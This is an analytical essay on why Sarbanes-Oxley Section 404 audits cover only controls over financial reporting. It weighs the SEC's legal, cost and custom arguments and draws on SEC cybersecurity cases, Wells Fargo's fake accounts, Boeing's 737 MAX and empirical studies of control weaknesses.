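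To support the Section 302 certificates, the SEC created the category of "disclosure controls and procedures". These are designed to ensure that a company records, processes, summarises and reports on time everything it must disclose in its securities filings. They include procedures for getting information to senior managers in time for them to decide what to disclose. For example, a rule that plant managers must report serious accidents to the legal department within a day could be a disclosure control, because it helps the company describe its risks accurately even if an accident doesn't affect the accounts.

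Many commenters on the SEC's proposals said they could not tell disclosure controls from ICFR. The two overlap heavily because financial statements are among the things a company must disclose. Some commenters suggested that ICFR was a subset of disclosure controls, but the SEC thought this would not be true at every company. Its example was a rule that two people must sign each cheque. The rule protects cash, so it can be part of ICFR under clause 3, but a company could reasonably decide that it does not affect whether the right information gets into its filings.

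Disclosure controls also cover much less than COSO's compliance objective. If a company breaches environmental law and must disclose the breach, these controls should bring it to the attention of the people who write the annual report. They do not cover preventing the breach.

Management evaluates disclosure controls every quarter with the two certifying officers, and the company publishes the officers' conclusion. These evaluations may concentrate on recent changes and known weak spots. Management fully evaluates ICFR once a year, and each quarter looks only for changes that have materially affected it or are likely to. The SEC had proposed a full quarterly evaluation of ICFR, but dropped the idea after 21 of the 25 commenters opposed it, many because of the cost.

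No auditor attests to the evaluation of disclosure controls, mainly because of how the Act is structured. Section 404(b) ties the auditor's attestation to management's assessment of ICFR, while Section 302 relies on the officers' signatures and gives the auditor no comparable task.

In 2003 an auditor would also have lacked obvious criteria for judging disclosure controls. The SEC requires management to judge ICFR against a recognised framework that is unbiased, reasonably complete and able to give consistent results. COSO's framework qualified, but its reporting category did not cover non-financial reports until 2013. The lack of criteria has since been a weaker reason for leaving disclosure controls unaudited, but Congress has not changed the law.

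### Cybersecurity and "internal accounting controls"

Clause 3 makes defences against hackers part of ICFR only where a breach could have a material effect on the financial statements, even though a company's computer network is an asset in the everyday sense and a hacker is plainly an unauthorised user. A Section 404 auditor therefore has less reason to examine how the company protects its customers' files than how it protects its accounting system, unless figures in the accounts depend on those files.

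The SEC tried a broader approach to cybersecurity under the 1977 Act's requirement of "internal accounting controls", now Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act. The term resembles ICFR, but the SEC can enforce this requirement with a penalty, and no auditor gives a yearly opinion under it. The 1977 rule that people may access assets only as management has authorised also lacks clause 3's condition about a material effect on the accounts.

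R.R. Donnelley & Sons, a Chicago provider of business communications and marketing services, suffered a ransomware attack in late 2021. The SEC described the attack in *In the Matter of R.R. Donnelley & Sons Co* (2024), an order the company agreed to without admitting or denying the findings. Donnelley's detection systems began issuing alerts on November 29. An outside security contractor reviewed the alerts first, passed three to Donnelley's staff, and held back at least 20 others about the same activity. The staff reviewed the three but did not disconnect the infected machines. They began to respond actively on December 23, after another company with access to the network noticed something odd. By then the attackers had encrypted computers and copied 70 gigabytes of data, including data belonging to 29 of Donnelley's 22,000 clients.

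Donnelley's investigation found no evidence that the attackers had reached its financial systems or accounting data. The SEC nevertheless treated the company's computer systems and networks as "assets" under the 1977 provision and concluded that Donnelley had failed to control access to them. It faulted the company for not telling staff and the contractor which alerts to deal with first, and for supervising the contractor poorly. It also found that Donnelley's disclosure controls had failed, because the company had no adequate procedure for getting news of cyber incidents to the people who decided what to tell investors. Donnelley paid a $2.125 million penalty, but the SEC made no finding that its ICFR was ineffective.

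In *Hey, look, there's a hoof cleaner!* (2024), SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented from the finding on accounting controls and accused the agency of using the provision like a Swiss Army knife, with a tool for any corporate practice it wanted to change. They cited Statement on Auditing Standards No. 1, from which Congress had taken the provision's wording. In that standard, safeguarding assets meant protecting them against loss from intentional or unintentional errors in processing transactions and handling the assets involved. On this reading, "assets" are things a company exchanges, transfers or uses in transactions, such as cash. A computer may process the transactions, but the commissioners thought controls over the computer belonged in the old category of administrative controls.

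The commissioners contrasted the case with a 2018 SEC report about companies that fell for fake emails. In some of those frauds, criminals posed as suppliers and sent doctored invoices with new bank details, and staff paid them. One employee had ignored a rule that two people must authorise each wire transfer. They accepted that these were accounting failures because the criminals were after cash and the weak controls were over payments, whereas Donnelley's attackers took data. If stealing data was enough to show an accounting failure, the commissioners argued, the SEC could treat any security practice it disliked as an accounting violation and punish companies that were victims of a crime.

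The commissioners have the stronger historical argument, because Congress copied the accountants' list and the accountants were writing about transactions. The SEC could point out that the provision uses the word "assets" without qualifying it. But the commissioners' distinction between computers and cash would be too sharp for a Section 404 audit, because auditors test controls over computer systems when the accounts depend on them.

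A federal court considered the issue a month later. The SEC had sued SolarWinds, a software company, and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, after hackers used the company's product to break into its customers' networks. Among other claims, the SEC alleged that the company's weak cybersecurity breached the 1977 provision. Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024), a law firm's briefing, describes this as a federal court's first chance to evaluate the theory. Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed the claim, along with most of the others, on July 18, 2024. He read "accounting" as limiting the provision to controls over a company's financial accounting, so it does not cover defences against hackers in general.

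The fraud claims that survived concerned a "Security Statement" in which SolarWinds had described its password protection and access controls. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, the judge found that the statement was misleading by a wide margin if the SEC's allegations were true. SolarWinds could therefore still be liable for what it had told people about its security, even though the 1977 provision did not require it to have those security measures.

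No court decided those remaining claims. The parties told the judge on July 2, 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On November 20 they ended the case with the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025). The dismissal was "with prejudice", which means the SEC cannot sue SolarWinds or its CISO again over the same alleged conduct. The SEC said the dismissal was an exercise of its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

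The 2024 ruling is the view of one trial judge, which other judges may find persuasive but need not follow. The Donnelley settlement is weaker authority for the opposite view, because no judge tested the SEC's reasoning. Neither case changed the scope of a Section 404 audit. If the SEC had won against SolarWinds, companies would have had a wider duty to protect their networks, but auditors would still have given an opinion only on ICFR.

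### One control at a chemical plant

A single control can serve all three of COSO's objectives but be good enough for only one of them. For example, a chemical plant might have a tank that holds about 500,000 litres of solvent, worth $1 a litre. Every evening an operator reads the level in the tank and compares it with the level implied by the day's deliveries and withdrawals. The operator has to investigate any gap of more than 1% of the tank's contents, or about 5,000 litres. The operator attributes a smaller gap to measurement error and enters the measured level in the stock records.

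Under the operations objective, the check is meant to catch leaks before they waste solvent or start a fire, but it does this badly. A leak of 4,000 litres a day would never trigger an investigation, so the plant would lose 360,000 litres in a 90-day quarter. A safety engineer would want a much lower threshold, and probably a sensor that sounds an alarm immediately.

For compliance, the standard comes from the law. Suppose the plant's environmental permit requires the company to report any release of more than 200 litres within 24 hours. The evening check can't reliably detect a release of that size, so the company could break its permit without knowing it. A compliance auditor would find the control deficient even if every operator had followed the procedure.

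The reporting objective requires the company's accounts to show the right amount of solvent. The operator enters the measured level each evening, so the recorded stock stays close to the actual amount even as the solvent drains away. If the company relies on these records for its accounts and the stock is large enough to matter, this evening check is part of ICFR, and a Section 404 auditor could properly find it effective. If an outside surveyor measures the tank at the end of every quarter and the company corrects its books to match, the accounts no longer depend on the evening check, and the auditor may not need to test it.

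The leak could also lead to a large fine or clean-up bill. The auditor would then have reason to examine how news of leaks reaches the company's lawyers and accountants, and how they estimate the cost. If the regulator discovers the leak and proposes a $6 million penalty, ICFR covers how the company records that penalty, but lowering the 5,000-litre threshold is still up to the plant.

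## Why operations and compliance controls were left unaudited

A few commenters wanted a broader definition. The SEC agreed with them that risk management and corporate governance were "important objectives", but left them out for three reasons. It believed that Section 404 was about financial reporting. Many commenters had said that even the narrow definition would be expensive. And independent accountants had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting, or attested to what managers said about them.

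These reasons concern legal authority, cost and custom, and none implies that the excluded controls matter less. The SEC never suggested that a wrong inventory figure was worse than a faulty pressure valve, which can kill people even if no statute covers it.

### The limits of the statute

The SEC said its most important reason was legal. Its rules implemented Section 404, in which Congress had asked for a report on controls "for financial reporting". Using that section to require reports on factory safety would have gone beyond what Congress had enacted.

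This argument is convincing as it applies to auditors. Under Section 404(b), the auditor attests to management's assessment, so if the assessment covers only financial reporting, the attestation does too. The argument is less convincing for the certifications that chief executives and chief financial officers sign under Section 302, where Congress wrote "internal controls" without qualification. The SEC used the narrow definition there too, partly to spare companies and investors another term. It could perhaps have required the officers to certify a wider set of controls, but no auditor would have checked those certifications.

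Section 404 also forbids companies to make the attestation a separate engagement, so the firm that audits the accounts has to examine the controls as well. If the SEC had read "internal control" in COSO's full sense, the accountants auditing a pipeline company would have had to sign an opinion on its pipelines, because the company could not have hired an engineering firm to do it instead.

The legal argument bound the SEC, but Congress could have left out the words "for financial reporting" or allowed a second firm to do part of the work. Lawmakers drafting a new audit law can ignore the argument.

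### The cost of the narrow audit

The cost argument is that the narrow audit was already a heavy burden and a wider one would be heavier. Some evidence for this existed long before 2003. Johnston was vice president of internal audit at TRW, a large manufacturer that decided in 1987 to document its internal accounting controls formally. In *Does the COSO report pass muster?*, he reported that the work took almost three years worldwide and left out manufacturing, marketing, human resources and general management, all of which COSO's framework includes. Johnston feared that documenting every internal control would be very slow and expensive, and he was not counting the work of having outside auditors test them.

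The SEC had little data on what even the narrow version would cost. It estimated an average of $1.24 billion a year over the first three years, or about $91,000 per company. It assumed that the second and third years would each take 75% less work than the first, which implies a first-year cost of roughly $180,000 per company. The estimate covered management's assessment but not the auditor's fee, because the Act itself required the attestation and the PCAOB would set the standards for it. Intel had complained that the SEC's original estimate was too low by a factor of at least 100, and the SEC revised its figures after speaking to several commenters.

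The actual costs were much larger. A 2005 survey by the consultancy CRA International put the average cost of implementation at $7.3 million for larger companies and $1.5 million for smaller ones, according to *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Cunningham's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee. Costs then fell by 16% to 31% as companies finished the one-off work and learned to do the rest.

The survey and the SEC's estimate aren't directly comparable, because the SEC left out auditors' fees and averaged in thousands of small businesses. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) used a 2013 study to calculate that auditors' fees made up almost half of Section 404 costs at companies that needed an attestation. If the same was true in the early years, a rough correction puts smaller companies' spending on their own part of the work at about $750,000, around four times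 what the SEC's assumptions imply for the first year.

A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti found that internal compliance cost an average of about $700,000 at companies with one location and $1.6 million at those with ten or more. Inflation since 2003 explains only a small part of the difference from $91,000. To estimate the auditor's share, GAO followed 98 companies between 2019 and 2023 as they lost their exemption from attestation. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, and some companies pay auditors to look at their controls early.

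All these numbers are uncertain. GAO's sample does not represent public companies in general, auditors rarely bill separately for the work on controls, and companies use the same software and staff for controls and for other purposes. Witnesses also disagreed about the trend. One audit committee member told GAO that the company's auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and blamed the PCAOB's demands for the increase, but PCAOB officials said the standard had not changed since 2007.

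It is also unclear how much of the expense the law required. Langevoort (2006), in *Internal Controls After Sarbanes-Oxley*, argued that companies were probably spending more than a reasonable reading of the law and rules required, influenced by people who profited from the extra work. He thought Section 404 was fundamentally a beneficial reform, but that this overselling put its political future at risk. If he was right, an audit of this scope need not cost as much as the early ones did. But the same people would presumably have oversold a wider audit too.

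The 13% increase may also be a poor guide to the cost of a wider audit, because it paid for an addition to an audit the company was already buying from a firm that knew its accounting systems. An auditor of safety inspections would have had no existing audit to build on.

The main gap in the SEC's cost argument is that the agency never estimated what a wider audit would cost or what losses it might prevent. Congress could have required audits of only a few operations controls whose failure would be disastrous, but the SEC treated the alternative as an audit of everything. Any control audit has to justify its cost, but testing less or covering fewer companies can limit that cost. The SEC's 2026 proposal takes the second approach and would newly exempt 26.7% of registered companies from attestation, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status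 Determinations*.

### The habits of accountants

The argument from custom is that a national law is a poor way to try out a new kind of audit. If accountants had no settled method of attesting to controls over operations or legal compliance, thousands of companies would have had to pay for these audits while the profession worked out a method.

By 2003, however, accounting firms were already selling services well outside financial reporting. Cunningham (2004) describes this expansion in *The Appeal and Limits of Internal Controls to Fight Fraud*, excerpts of which he attached to his 2025 testimony. One of his examples is KPMG's "ethics process management", a service that dealt with six risks, including sexual harassment, environmental contamination, antitrust violations and race discrimination. In the mid-1990s, a committee of the accountants' institute predicted that risk assessment work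 could grow to between 10% and 20% of annual audit fees.

These examples weaken the argument but don't refute it, because a client who buys an ethics review can agree with the firm on what it will examine and who will read the result. But under Section 404, the auditor must publish an opinion on whether the controls are effective, and strangers may rely on it when they buy shares.

But accountants were not used to that either, even for financial controls. *The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004), a lecture by an accounting professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), made this point as companies were preparing for the first Section 404 reports. Auditors had long assessed controls privately and reported problems to management. Reporting publicly on whether controls were effective had been much harder, and people in Britain had argued about it throughout the 1990s. Auditors preferred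 to comment on how managers reached their conclusions. Congress required public reports on financial controls anyway, so custom can't have been a decisive objection to public reports on other controls.

In 2003, the SEC had to work with the wording of Section 404 and the habits of American accountants, but a new law with different auditors could avoid both. The SEC did not list the arguments that follow, and most of them would come up again in any proposal to audit controls.

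### A shared yardstick

An audit opinion is useful to outsiders only if another competent auditor, looking at the same evidence, would probably reach the same conclusion. Both auditors therefore need a standard that the company did not choose. Accounting rules provide one for financial statements, but operations usually have no comparable standard.

COSO's airline wants 90% of its flights to leave on time. A rival might aim for 75%, keep fewer spare aircraft and charge lower fares. No rule makes either target wrong. If auditors judged each airline's controls against its own target, the rival could get a clean opinion more easily by aiming lower, and a reader who compared the two opinions would learn very little. The airlines don't have the same freedom to choose how they record ticket sales.

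COSO's framework partly fills the gap, because its five components apply to all three kinds of objective. An auditor could ask whether the airline assesses its risks and monitors its results, whatever target it has set. But the framework doesn't set a threshold for a serious failure. Section 404 auditors can judge how serious a failure is by the risk of a misstatement in the accounts. For an audit of operations, someone would have to decide how many late flights, or how many injuries to baggage handlers, would count as material.

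Some fields already have standards that an auditor could use as criteria, much as a financial auditor uses accounting rules. Engineers publish codes for pressure vessels, and aviation authorities approve maintenance schedules for aircraft. Financial auditors also have to use judgement, for example about what unsold stock is worth, so a standard can be useful without settling every case.

The yardstick argument does not explain why compliance controls were left out. A legal limit on river pollution comes from outside the company and applies to its competitors too. Many legal duties are also at least as precise as the accounting rules for valuing stock, though some laws are vague, and an auditor might struggle to say what "reasonable care" requires in a particular factory.

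### Results that a company cannot control

Another argument is that an auditor who called controls over operations "effective" might seem to promise that the company would meet its goals. COSO cautions that, where outside events affect results, these controls can assure managers only that they will know how far the company is meeting those goals.

This limits what an auditor could say about operations, but an auditor could still check whether the board gets accurate information about them. Suppose a hospital's board wants fewer patients to catch infections on its wards. The hospital can't control how many patients arrive already ill, but it can make sure the board gets an accurate weekly count of new infections. An auditor could take a sample of patient records, look for infections that began on the ward, and tell the board how many were missing from its figures.

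Such an audit would be much like an audit of financial reporting, except that it would cover an internal report instead of the published accounts. It would show whether the board knew how many patients were falling ill, but not whether the board was doing enough about it, so a patient would be wrong to take a clean opinion to mean that the hospital was safe.

COSO's caveat also doesn't apply to every operations objective, as COSO accepted in its 2013 framework. Bad weather can delay a flight, but it has much less effect on whether mechanics inspect an engine on schedule. An auditor could therefore give a stronger opinion on engine inspections than on punctuality, even though both are operations objectives.

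### Expertise, lawsuits and inspectors

Three further objections depend more on who does the audit and in which industry.

One reason is that accountants don't know enough about controls outside financial reporting. Cunningham wrote in 2004 that auditors have the most experience with financial controls and can therefore judge the weaknesses of those controls fairly reliably. When they apply the same tools to controls that serve other policies, he argued, the "limits multiply". Even in ordinary audits, auditors need to understand the business as well as its controls. He compared a company that sells only ice cream in the United States with one that sells a range of consumer products in 100 countries. The same controls carry more risk in the second company, and an auditor who knows only the controls may miss this.

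Engineers, doctors or lawyers could audit the parts that accountants don't understand. Section 404 made this harder by banning a separate engagement, but another law need not do the same. Specialists would still need some training in audit methods, such as how to choose a sample and when to distrust a document. The need for expertise is therefore a reason to choose the auditor carefully and to allow time for a new profession to develop. It would be a reason against the audit only if nobody knew how to tell a good control from a bad one.

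One objection is that the threat of lawsuits would make auditors refuse the work, or protect themselves so thoroughly that their reports would be useless. If an auditor reported that a refinery's safety controls were effective and the refinery exploded three months later, injured workers, neighbours and shareholders might all sue, and the damages could be thousands of times the auditor's fee. Power agreed that fear of liability made auditors hesitate to give public opinions on controls, and he called effectiveness itself "elusive".

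Lawmakers could cap damages or specify who may sue, but Power thought that changing the law would make only a small difference. He doubted that liability was the main reason for defensive reports, and thought that firms and individuals now protected themselves out of habit. Congress also gave auditors the work on ICFR even though they faced large claims from investors over financial statements. The threat of lawsuits is therefore a reason to set the terms of an audit carefully, though if Power is right, better terms might not make reports franker.

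One objection to auditing operations and compliance controls is that companies would pay twice. Environmental agencies already inspect factories and bank examiners already inspect banks, so a private auditor might only repeat their work. This objection is reasonable in industries where officials visit often and examine the controls themselves. Banking is the clearest case, and Congress later repealed the compliance testing that accountants had done for banks.

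Government inspection is not always a good substitute for an audit of compliance controls. An inspector who measures a factory's waste on a Tuesday learns whether the factory is breaking the law that day, while an auditor of controls would examine what keeps it within the law for the rest of the year. Some regulators also rely on a company's own controls when they decide how closely to watch it. Power described how the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, put more resources into firms it thought riskier and went easier on those with good control systems. Such a regulator needs a sound opinion of the controls, and an independent audit could help it form one. Financial reporting had official supervision too, since companies had to file their accounts with the SEC, and Congress still thought an outside audit was worth having.

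### The case for a wider scope, and its critics

The SEC recorded the request for a broader definition in one sentence and did not give the commenters' reasons, but the request is easy to defend. Investors lose money when a company is badly run or breaks the law, as well as when its accounts are false. If a Section 404 audit is meant to protect investors, controls that prevent large losses should matter to investors at least as much as controls that record them. The GAO had a similar concern in 1992, when it complained that COSO was neglecting legal compliance.

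A defender of the narrow scope could reply that securities law gives investors reliable information and lets them choose their own risks. Some shareholders want a company that takes risks, and they elect a board to decide how much risk to take. This argument doesn't address the danger to people who live next to a refinery, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was written to protect investors.

Cunningham raised a different objection to control audits, and it counts against widening them. He argued that when a law requires an audit, companies have a reason to prefer controls that an auditor can check, even if others would work better. His example is a university proposal to have academics with research grants fill in time-sheets. An auditor could easily confirm that everyone had completed them. But the scheme would have encouraged academics to read more and to write and teach less, and accurate time-sheets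 would not have shown whether the research was any good.

He saw the same problem in Section 404 two decades later. In his 2025 testimony he reported practitioners' complaints that audit teams had spent so long documenting controls that they had less time for difficult accounting judgements, but he gave no measurement of the lost time. He recommended exempting more low-revenue companies and prioritising the accuracy of the accounts over the audit of controls.

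Cunningham also argued that auditors should often test the result directly. This is good advice for accounts, because an auditor who doubts the controls over cash can ask the bank for the balance. An auditor could likewise check a storage tank for leaks instead of reading the procedure for finding them. But direct testing helps much less with rare disasters. A refinery that has not exploded in ten years may have excellent controls or may have been lucky, and testing the result can't show which. An auditor has to examine the controls, even though some of the most important ones, such as an operator's willingness to stop production when something seems wrong, are hard to check.

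Power worried about what audits do to professional judgement. He distinguished primary risks, such as the risk that the accounts are wrong, from secondary risks, such as the risk that the auditor will be blamed. He argued that as organisations add controls and keep records to show they have followed them, people spend more of their time on secondary risks. He gave the example of university references, which academics had made so bland that employers were hiring consultants to investigate candidates instead. He expected auditors' reports on controls to become similarly bland, with standard, defensive wording.

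Langevoort thought Section 404 was a good reform that people had oversold, and Cunningham wanted to apply its audit requirement to fewer companies. Power wanted attitudes to change, so that auditors had room for honest professional judgement and the public accepted that a reasonable judgement may later prove wrong. By his reasoning, adding safety or legal compliance to an auditor's duties would do little good if the auditor were still afraid to give an opinion that might prove wrong.

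His earlier research gives some reason to take this seriously for audits of operations. Value-for-money audits were meant to examine whether public policies achieved their aims, but according to LSE's summary of his work, they tended to focus attention on measurable outputs and cost efficiency. A hospital auditor might similarly count completed hand-washing forms, because it is much harder to find out whether the forms have prevented any infections.

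## What clean audit opinions missed, and what they picked up

The SEC never estimated what a wider audit might save, and we can't know what would have happened since 2004 under a different law. But some companies, Wells Fargo and Boeing being two of the best known, had serious failures outside their accounts while auditors were giving their financial controls clean opinions. Researchers have also compared thousands of companies to see whether those with weak financial controls tend to have poor operations too. If they do, investors may get some indirect warning about parts of a company that the auditor never examined.

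### Wells Fargo's unauthorised accounts

Between 2011 and 2015, thousands of employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank paid staff incentives for selling more products, and the false accounts helped them qualify. In September 2016, the bank settled with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other authorities. Early estimates were of over two million accounts, and Warren (2018), a senator from Massachusetts, later put the number at more than three million.

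KPMG, the bank's auditor, concluded in each of those five years that Wells Fargo had maintained effective ICFR. In October 2016, Warren and three other senators wrote to ask why none of these audits had raised concerns about the illegal behaviour (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2016). They also asked whether KPMG had known about it, whether anyone at the bank had misled the auditors, and whether KPMG still stood by its opinions.

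Doughtie (2016), KPMG's chief executive, replied a month later that the auditors had known about some of the misconduct. They had interviewed the bank's investigators and lawyers and read reports to its board. They knew of an investigation that began in 2013 into "simulated funding" in Southern California, after which the bank dismissed several employees, including branch managers and an area manager. In 2015 they followed a lawsuit by the Los Angeles City Attorney and read an outside consultant's review of the bank's sales incentives. KPMG was satisfied that the right managers already knew about the misconduct, so it had nothing new to report to them.

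KPMG nevertheless stood by all five opinions. Suppose a customer has $1,000 in a savings account and an employee moves $400 of it into a new account without asking. The bank still owes the customer $1,000, and its balance sheet shows only total deposits, so the transfer doesn't change it. The false accounts did generate fees, which the consultant estimated at less than $5 million over five years. Doughtie added that none of the people involved worked in financial reporting or could influence it.

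Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that a misstatement below 5% of pre-tax profit is probably immaterial. Wells Fargo made roughly $34 billion before tax in 2015, so 5% was about $1.7 billion. The fees averaged at most $1 million a year, or 0.003% of pre-tax profit. Warren (2017) put the bank's settlements with government bodies at nearly $200 million, or about 0.6%, and a correctly recorded penalty isn't a misstatement at all.

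The percentage alone doesn't settle whether a misstatement is material. Since 1999, SEC staff have told companies and auditors to consider other factors too, such as whether a small misstatement hides an unlawful transaction. The fees on false accounts were income from breaking the law, so a critic could argue that they were material despite their size. When Doughtie wrote, however, the PCAOB had not disciplined KPMG over the Wells Fargo audits.

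The senators had a better argument in April 2017, after the bank's independent directors published their investigation. The directors traced the problem to the bank's corporate structure and misconduct by its top executives, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senators Raise Concerns with Accounting Regulator about Wells Fargo Auditor KPMG* (2017). That is a failure of the control environment, which reliable financial statements also depend on. If executives would tolerate fake customer accounts to keep sales growing, an auditor had good reason to ask whether they would tolerate false profits. KPMG's point that nobody in financial reporting took part is relevant but doesn't fully answer this, because top executives can influence a bank's financial statements without working in financial reporting.

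Wells Fargo did give investors a misleading number, but outside its financial statements. A later letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office pointed out that the chief executive, John Stumpf, had promoted the bank's "cross-sell ratio", the average number of accounts per customer. Every false account raised the ratio. Because the ratio falls under disclosure controls, no auditor had attested to the controls behind it. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal investigations into its sales practices, including $500 million to the SEC for misleading investors. The Federal Reserve also capped the bank's growth from 2018 to 2025. The misconduct cost shareholders a lot of money, even though it had barely affected the financial statements.

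An audit of compliance controls would very probably have produced a different opinion. KPMG, the executives and the board's audit committee all knew of improper sales, though not how many there were, but none of them had a duty to report publicly on whether the bank's controls prevented them. An auditor could have run a simple test by drawing new accounts at random from the bank's central records and asking the customers whether they had wanted them. If one new account in fifty was false, a sample of 300 would contain about six, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 0.2%.

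The auditor would have had to do this independently. Until January 2017, the bank gave branch managers 24 hours' notice of its internal reviews. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2017) published a letter warning that staff could have used that time to hide evidence. An auditor who relied on those reviews might have given the compliance controls a clean opinion too.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

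Boeing's failure was in engineering and in its dealings with a safety regulator. The 737 MAX airliner had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The plane had two such sensors, but the software relied on only one at a time. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia after a faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft.

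The certification process did not catch the danger. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development and extended it to low-speed flight. In a 2021 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. As a result, the pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS.

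In February 2019, between the two crashes, Boeing's auditor, Deloitte & Touche, gave the company's ICFR a clean opinion. Deloitte concluded that, as of December 31, 2018, Boeing had effective controls for producing reliable financial statements, measured against COSO's 2013 framework. The opinion did not cover whether the aircraft was safe, whether engineers had analysed the failure of a single sensor, or whether staff had told the FAA the truth.

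Three months after the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing (2019) announced record revenue of $101.1 billion for 2018, and its chief executive praised "strong core operating performance". As far as anyone has shown, the revenue figure was accurate, since Boeing had delivered the planes and airlines had paid for them.

The auditors did have to consider Boeing's forecasts of sales and production costs for the 737 programme, because Boeing spreads the expected cost of building an aircraft over the number it expects to sell. A flaw that could ground the whole fleet would invalidate these forecasts, but checking them doesn't require reading the flight software. Once regulators had grounded the plane, the financial effects soon appeared in the accounts. In July 2019 Boeing announced a charge of $4.9 billion after tax, mainly for compensating airlines. ICFR covered the controls over estimating that charge,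 as it would for an expected fine.

The direct costs at Wells Fargo were small for years, while those at Boeing were enormous but came after the year of the clean opinion. A lower materiality threshold would not have helped much in either case, because the auditors were testing for errors in the accounts and the failures were not in the accounts.

It is less certain that a wider audit would have found Boeing's problem. Accountants could not have found it, but aviation engineers might have, by comparing the version of MCAS in the early safety analysis with the version installed on the plane and asking what would happen if its sensor failed. They could also have interviewed the employees who did the FAA's delegated checking. An auditor of the control environment looks for evidence such as Boeing's 2016 survey, in which 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure, according to the House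 of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes.

But the FAA had engineers too, and it certified the plane. People who withhold information from a regulator may also withhold it from an auditor. The right test is also easier to name after the crashes than it would have been in 2016, when auditors would have had a whole aircraft to examine and MCAS was one small part of it. An audit of Boeing's certification controls would plausibly have uncovered the pressure on staff and the poor tracking of design changes. It is much harder to say whether the auditors would have recognised MCAS as deadly.

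### Signs of operational weakness in financial audits

Two famous cases can't show how often this happens, and people remember them because they went so badly. Studies of large samples examine a different question: whether companies with weak financial controls also run less well. There is good reason to expect that they do. If a paint company's records show 900 drums of a colour when the warehouse holds 1,000, the accounts will be wrong, and the buyer may order 100 drums that nobody needs.

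*Does Ineffective Internal Control over Financial Reporting affect a Firm's Operations?* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested this for inventory. It compared companies with material weaknesses in their inventory controls, meaning flaws that could let a material misstatement go undetected, with companies whose controls were effective. Its main measure was inventory turnover, the number of times a year a company sells and replaces its stock. According to Simplestudies' summary of the paper, *Impact of material weaknesses in internal controls on operational performance*, turnover averaged 8.37 at companies with the weaknesses and 14.03 at those without, so the first group held its stock for about 43 days and the second for about 26.

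This gap exaggerates the effect of the controls if the two groups are in different lines of business, since a grocer sells its stock much faster than a shipbuilder. The before-and-after results are more useful. After companies fixed weaknesses in tracking their inventory, their inventory turnover, sales, gross profit and operating cash flow rose. Companies with the weaknesses were also more likely to write down the value of their stock, as one would expect if goods sat in warehouses until they were obsolete.

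Cheng, Goh and Kim (2018), in *Internal Control and Operational Efficiency*, looked at whole companies and every kind of material weakness. They used 24,462 annual observations of 4,300 American companies from 2004 to 2013, leaving out banks, utilities and companies too small to need an auditor's attestation. About 7% of the observations had at least one material weakness. They measured efficiency by comparing each company's revenue with seven inputs, including property, the cost of goods sold and research spending. The most efficient companies in an industry scored 1, and the others scored lower the further they fell short.

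The average efficiency score was 0.572 for companies with a material weakness and 0.663 for those without one. Much of this difference arose because companies with weaknesses were also smaller and younger and had less free cash. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for these factors and the previous year's efficiency, a company with a weakness ranked about two percentiles lower in its industry, such as 56th instead of 58th out of 100. When they used the scores themselves instead of ranks, the difference shrank to 0.013. Adjusting for the previous year may hide part of a long-standing problem, because a company whose controls had been poor for years would already have been inefficient the year before. Even so, the effect is far too small for an investor to judge how well a company runs by its control opinion.

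Cheng and colleagues also followed the 915 companies that reported at least one weakness during the period, and found that efficiency rose after they fixed their weaknesses. The association was stronger for flaws in information technology and for a shortage of competent accounting staff, both of which can cause errors in many reports at once. Inventory weaknesses alone had no statistically significant link to overall efficiency, though fixing them was associated with an improvement. This suggests that the effects Feng and colleagues found may be real but too narrow to show up clearly in a company's overall results.

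The audit may also have benefits beyond uncovering weaknesses. *Does the Presence of an Internal Control Audit Affect Firm Operational Efficiency?* compared small companies that had their ICFR audited with small companies where only management reported on it. The audited companies were more efficient, even after the researchers adjusted for the strength of the underlying controls. The University of Kansas' *Controversial internal control audits improve operational efficiency for small firms, study finds* (2022) gives the researchers' two explanations, which are that auditors notice weaknesses managers would miss and that they recommend better practices. Companies exempted under the SEC's 2026 proposal might therefore lose some of that advice along with the audit opinion.

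### Data breaches and later accounting problems

The connection may also run the other way, with trouble in operations giving early warning of bad accounts. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Vyas (2014), in *Is Operational Control Risk Informative of Undetected Financial Reporting Deficiencies?*, asked whether operational failures could point to unreported weaknesses in financial controls. In the version published in 2018, their two indicators of operational risk were whether a company had suffered a data breach and an index they built from the text of its annual reports.

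Companies with more operational risk were more likely to report financial control weaknesses later, to restate their accounts and to receive SEC letters questioning their filings. They also paid higher audit fees. These patterns held after the researchers accounted for financial control weaknesses the companies were already reporting. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that official assessments of ICFR may be incomplete. If they are right, auditors who ignore operations may miss problems that matter even to an audit limited to financial reporting.

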